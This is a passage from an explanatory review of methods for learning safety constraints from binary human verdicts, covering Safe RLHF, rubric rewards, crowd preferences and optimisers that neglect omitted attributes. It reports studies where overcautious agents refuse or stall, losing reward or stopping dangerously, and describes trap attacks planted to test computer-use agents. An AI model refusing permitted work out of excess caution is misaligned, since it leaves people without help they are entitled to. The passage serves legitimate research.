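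The dead zone raises the predicted costs of all unsafe trajectories. This corrects the average, but the algorithm still can't distinguish the terrible trajectories from the rest because the binary labels don't record severity. Matching the share of unsafe trajectories doesn't help either, since that share depends only on whether each predicted cost is above or below zero. The designer also has to find a suitable starting width for the dead zone. With a width of 0.1 the agent still underestimated the costs, and with a width of 2 it became too cautious. The judgements came from the true cost function without errors, which Li and colleagues name as a limitation. It is uncertain how well the method would work with an expert who sometimes labels a safe trajectory unsafe, because the dead zone would raise the predicted cost of that trajectory too.

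### What happens to something the function leaves out

If no judged drive has broken a constraint, the fitted function may not reflect that constraint at all. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a powerful optimiser maximises a function with such an omission. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot maximises a fixed function that depends on only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another, and each attribute $k$ has a lowest possible value $b_k$.

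Their first theorem shows that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still higher, the robot could improve its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an included attribute.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 2, 4, 4 and 8, a total of 18, and cannot fall below zero. If the system maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement, both rise to 7.1 and the other two fall to zero. The sum of revenue and engagement more than doubles, from 6 to 14.1, but the total of all four values falls from 18 to 14.1. The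 best possible total is 20, with each value at 5.

In this example the loss is limited because nothing can fall below zero. The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited losses. Let $U$ be the person's utility. For every level $u$, the set of achievable states with $U \ge u$ must be compact, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while utility stays at or above $u$. This rules out, for example, a passenger for whom enough extra speed could make up for any loss of comfort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for any omitted attribute and any level $u$, full optimisation eventually drives utility down to $u$ or below, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

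Each condition corresponds to a case where the harm may be smaller: an omitted attribute has a harmless lowest value, it does not compete with the others for resources, or the robot stops optimising early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that discuss limiting the power of optimisation for this reason.

The theorem applies less directly to a function fitted to human judgements than to one that a designer writes. A designer has to think of each attribute, but an expert who watches a whole drive reacts to any attribute that visibly varies. The theorem also assumes that the function never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who can update the function as the world changes can gain from the robot's work, at least in theory. Collecting new judgements during training is one way to update it, but these judgements help only if the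 expert can see the attribute falling, and clips filmed from above don't show comfort.

### Separate judgements for separate wishes

The most direct remedy for an uninformative verdict is to ask for several. Dai and colleagues did this for language models, where helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. If a user asks how to commit a crime, a complete answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless, so an expert making a single comparison must weigh one quality against the other. Dai and colleagues had workers compare the two replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The workers also judged each reply separately, labelling it "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

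Dai and colleagues then defined a constrained problem using a reward function fitted to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost function fitted to the rest. They originally wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost and used a Lagrange multiplier to balance it against helpfulness. Human evaluators found that three rounds of training made a seven-billion-parameter model's replies significantly more helpful and more harmless. The method also balanced the two goals better than a fixed weighting did.

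In an average, harmless replies can offset harmful ones. If nine replies have a cost of −3 and the tenth a cost of 20, the average is −0.7 and the model meets the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which builds on Safe RLHF, argues that the method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy even this limit.

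Safe RLHF separates helpfulness from harm but merges 14 kinds of harm into one verdict. The workers had to consider all 14 categories anyway, so recording which one a reply violated would presumably have taken little extra time. In the car example, recording which constraint was violated would recover the information that merging 20 verdicts loses. It would also allow a separate limit for each constraint, so the car could be allowed to cross a lane marking occasionally but never to run a red light. Violations would be no more frequent, though, and the expert could only name constraints on the list.

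Since 2025, developers of language models have taken this further with rubrics, which are checklists that a grader, usually another language model, marks item by item. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains that a score for a whole reply may hide which part caused its success or failure, while short yes-or-no items give denser feedback. It also cites 2025 work in which such items made grading more reliable. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training on checklists gave significantly better results than training on rating-scale scores, and that it depended less on having a large model as the grader.

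People may not benefit from checklists in the same way, since the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study did worse with checklists than with comparisons.

Someone must also turn the marks into a reward, usually by adding up points, which brings back the problem of choosing penalty weights. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that different patterns of marks can then receive the same reward. They borrow a model from educational testing, in which some correct answers can reveal more about a student's ability than others. Their method treats the whole pattern of marks as evidence about one hidden quality, and it scored 1.7 points higher on average than a standard training method across four sets of tasks. It assumes that meeting any item is a sign of that quality. This is reasonable for the parts of a good explanation but not for constraints,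 since a reply that reveals a password is unacceptable even if it meets the other 19 items.

Requiring a reply to pass every item avoids this but compounds the grader's errors. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of the items that a reply meets, a perfect reply passes all 20 items only 67% of the time. Faulty items can also penalise a correct reply. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a language model write a checklist for each question about an image. To catch faulty items, the model must confirm that a trustworthy answer, if one is available, meets all essential items before the checklist is used. Each added item also means more grading, so the method of Yazdani and colleagues selects which items to check.

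### Experts with different goals and the same limits

Splitting the label requires knowing in advance what to separate. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to find the shared constraints in ordinary comparisons from many people. For example, passengers differ in how fast they want to go, but none wants to crash. Lin and Brown model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty of $-K$ for every unsafe step.

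If the penalty $K$ is large enough, everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. Over $L$ steps, the personal rewards of two trajectories can differ by at most $2L$ times the largest personal reward for a single step, so for 50 steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, a penalty above 100 is enough. Lin and Brown prove that, with such a penalty, a single reward function fitted to unlimited comparisons also ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

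However, the fitted function also contains the personal goals. If one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the function ranks all trajectories as that group would. A car that adds this function to the reward for a new task would avoid crashes but also tend towards that group's favourite speed.

Lin and Brown therefore reuse behaviour instead of the reward. Their algorithm learns a range of policies, each suited to one kind of person, and a higher-level policy for the new task chooses among them at every step. Each of these policies should avoid unsafe actions, so any combination of them should too.

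On six simulated tasks, the two versions of this method earned 92% and 93% of the reward of an agent that knew the true safety penalty. Their safety costs were 2% and 3% of those of an agent trained on the task alone. Adding the fitted reward with equal weight gave 82% of the reward and 5% of the safety cost. An agent that received separate comparisons about safety did best, with 104% of the reward and 1% of the safety cost, so asking about safety separately still helps when it is possible. Programs with identical safety rules stood in for people. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the programs' answers at random, the agents became less safe. Real people may also disagree about what counts as unsafe.

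### Keeping only the safe trajectories

Kang and colleagues planted traps for computer-use agents, with detectors that check the state after every step. If the agent falls into a trap, the whole trajectory counts as unsafe, even if the agent later undoes the damage. RLSF's evaluator follows the same rule, but Kang and colleagues use the verdicts to select demonstrations rather than to fit a cost function. From the 914 tasks with traps, they kept 460 trajectories in which an agent recognised the trap, avoided it and finished the task.

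Keeping only safe trajectories removes the need to find the step that made a trajectory unsafe, but the agent learns nothing from the discarded trajectories. Kang and colleagues combined these demonstrations with 2,199 of ordinary tasks and 81 in which the agent refuses, either because the request is harmful or because it cannot be completed safely. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on different mixtures, with the same number of training steps for each.

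| Demonstrations | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and traps | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The 81 refusals account for most of the improvement in safety. The demonstrations with traps mainly preserved the agent's ability to complete tasks. When more refusals replaced them, task completion fell by 6.5 percentage points and the agent avoided no more attacks. The safety test counts an attack as avoided even if the agent failed at the task, so these figures may overstate how often the agent recognised a danger. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then raised task completion to 54.2% and lowered attack avoidance only slightly, to 64.3%.

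### Whether the constraints have to be exact

An agent may not need to know each constraint to have a good policy. Together, the constraints divide behaviour into safe and unsafe parts, and the agent can learn the boundary between them without knowing how many constraints produced it. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) takes this approach for robots that may tip over or break a motor. Engineers can simulate such failures even when they cannot write down the conditions that cause them, so the method models the set of failures directly.

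This works best if the constraints resemble each other. Suppose all 20 of the car's constraints concern the distance to something, such as a car, a cyclist or a wall, and one example teaches the car to keep its distance from everything. The expert then needs about 15 drives to see a first violation with 95% probability, instead of 594. This doesn't help with a constraint unrelated to the others. With a single boundary, the car also can't work out which part to ignore when one rule no longer applies, for instance when a police officer waves it through a red light.

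A pretrained language model may already have learned the constraints. The refusals in Kang's experiment support this, since 81 examples are hardly enough to teach a model what is harmful. Kang and colleagues believe that the model could already refuse and mainly learned when to do so. In that case the labels only need to identify constraints the model has already learned, which takes far fewer labels than teaching them from scratch. But about a third of the attacks still succeeded, and pretraining cannot teach a model the rules of a particular company or the preferences of a particular passenger. The simulated robots in the other experiments started without any prior knowledge of the constraints.

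An agent that errs on the side of caution when it misjudges constraints loses reward, and the amount varies widely between tasks. RLSF lost only 6% of the reward on the speed-limited two-legged robot. In the tests by Li and colleagues, it lost 75% on the Goal task and ended with a negative return on the Button task. More constraints make the loss worse when the evaluator judges whole drives, because a larger share of harmless states is grouped with the unsafe ones. Caution also fails to protect people where inaction is dangerous, as when a car stops in the fast lane of a motorway because every manoeuvre looks unsafe.
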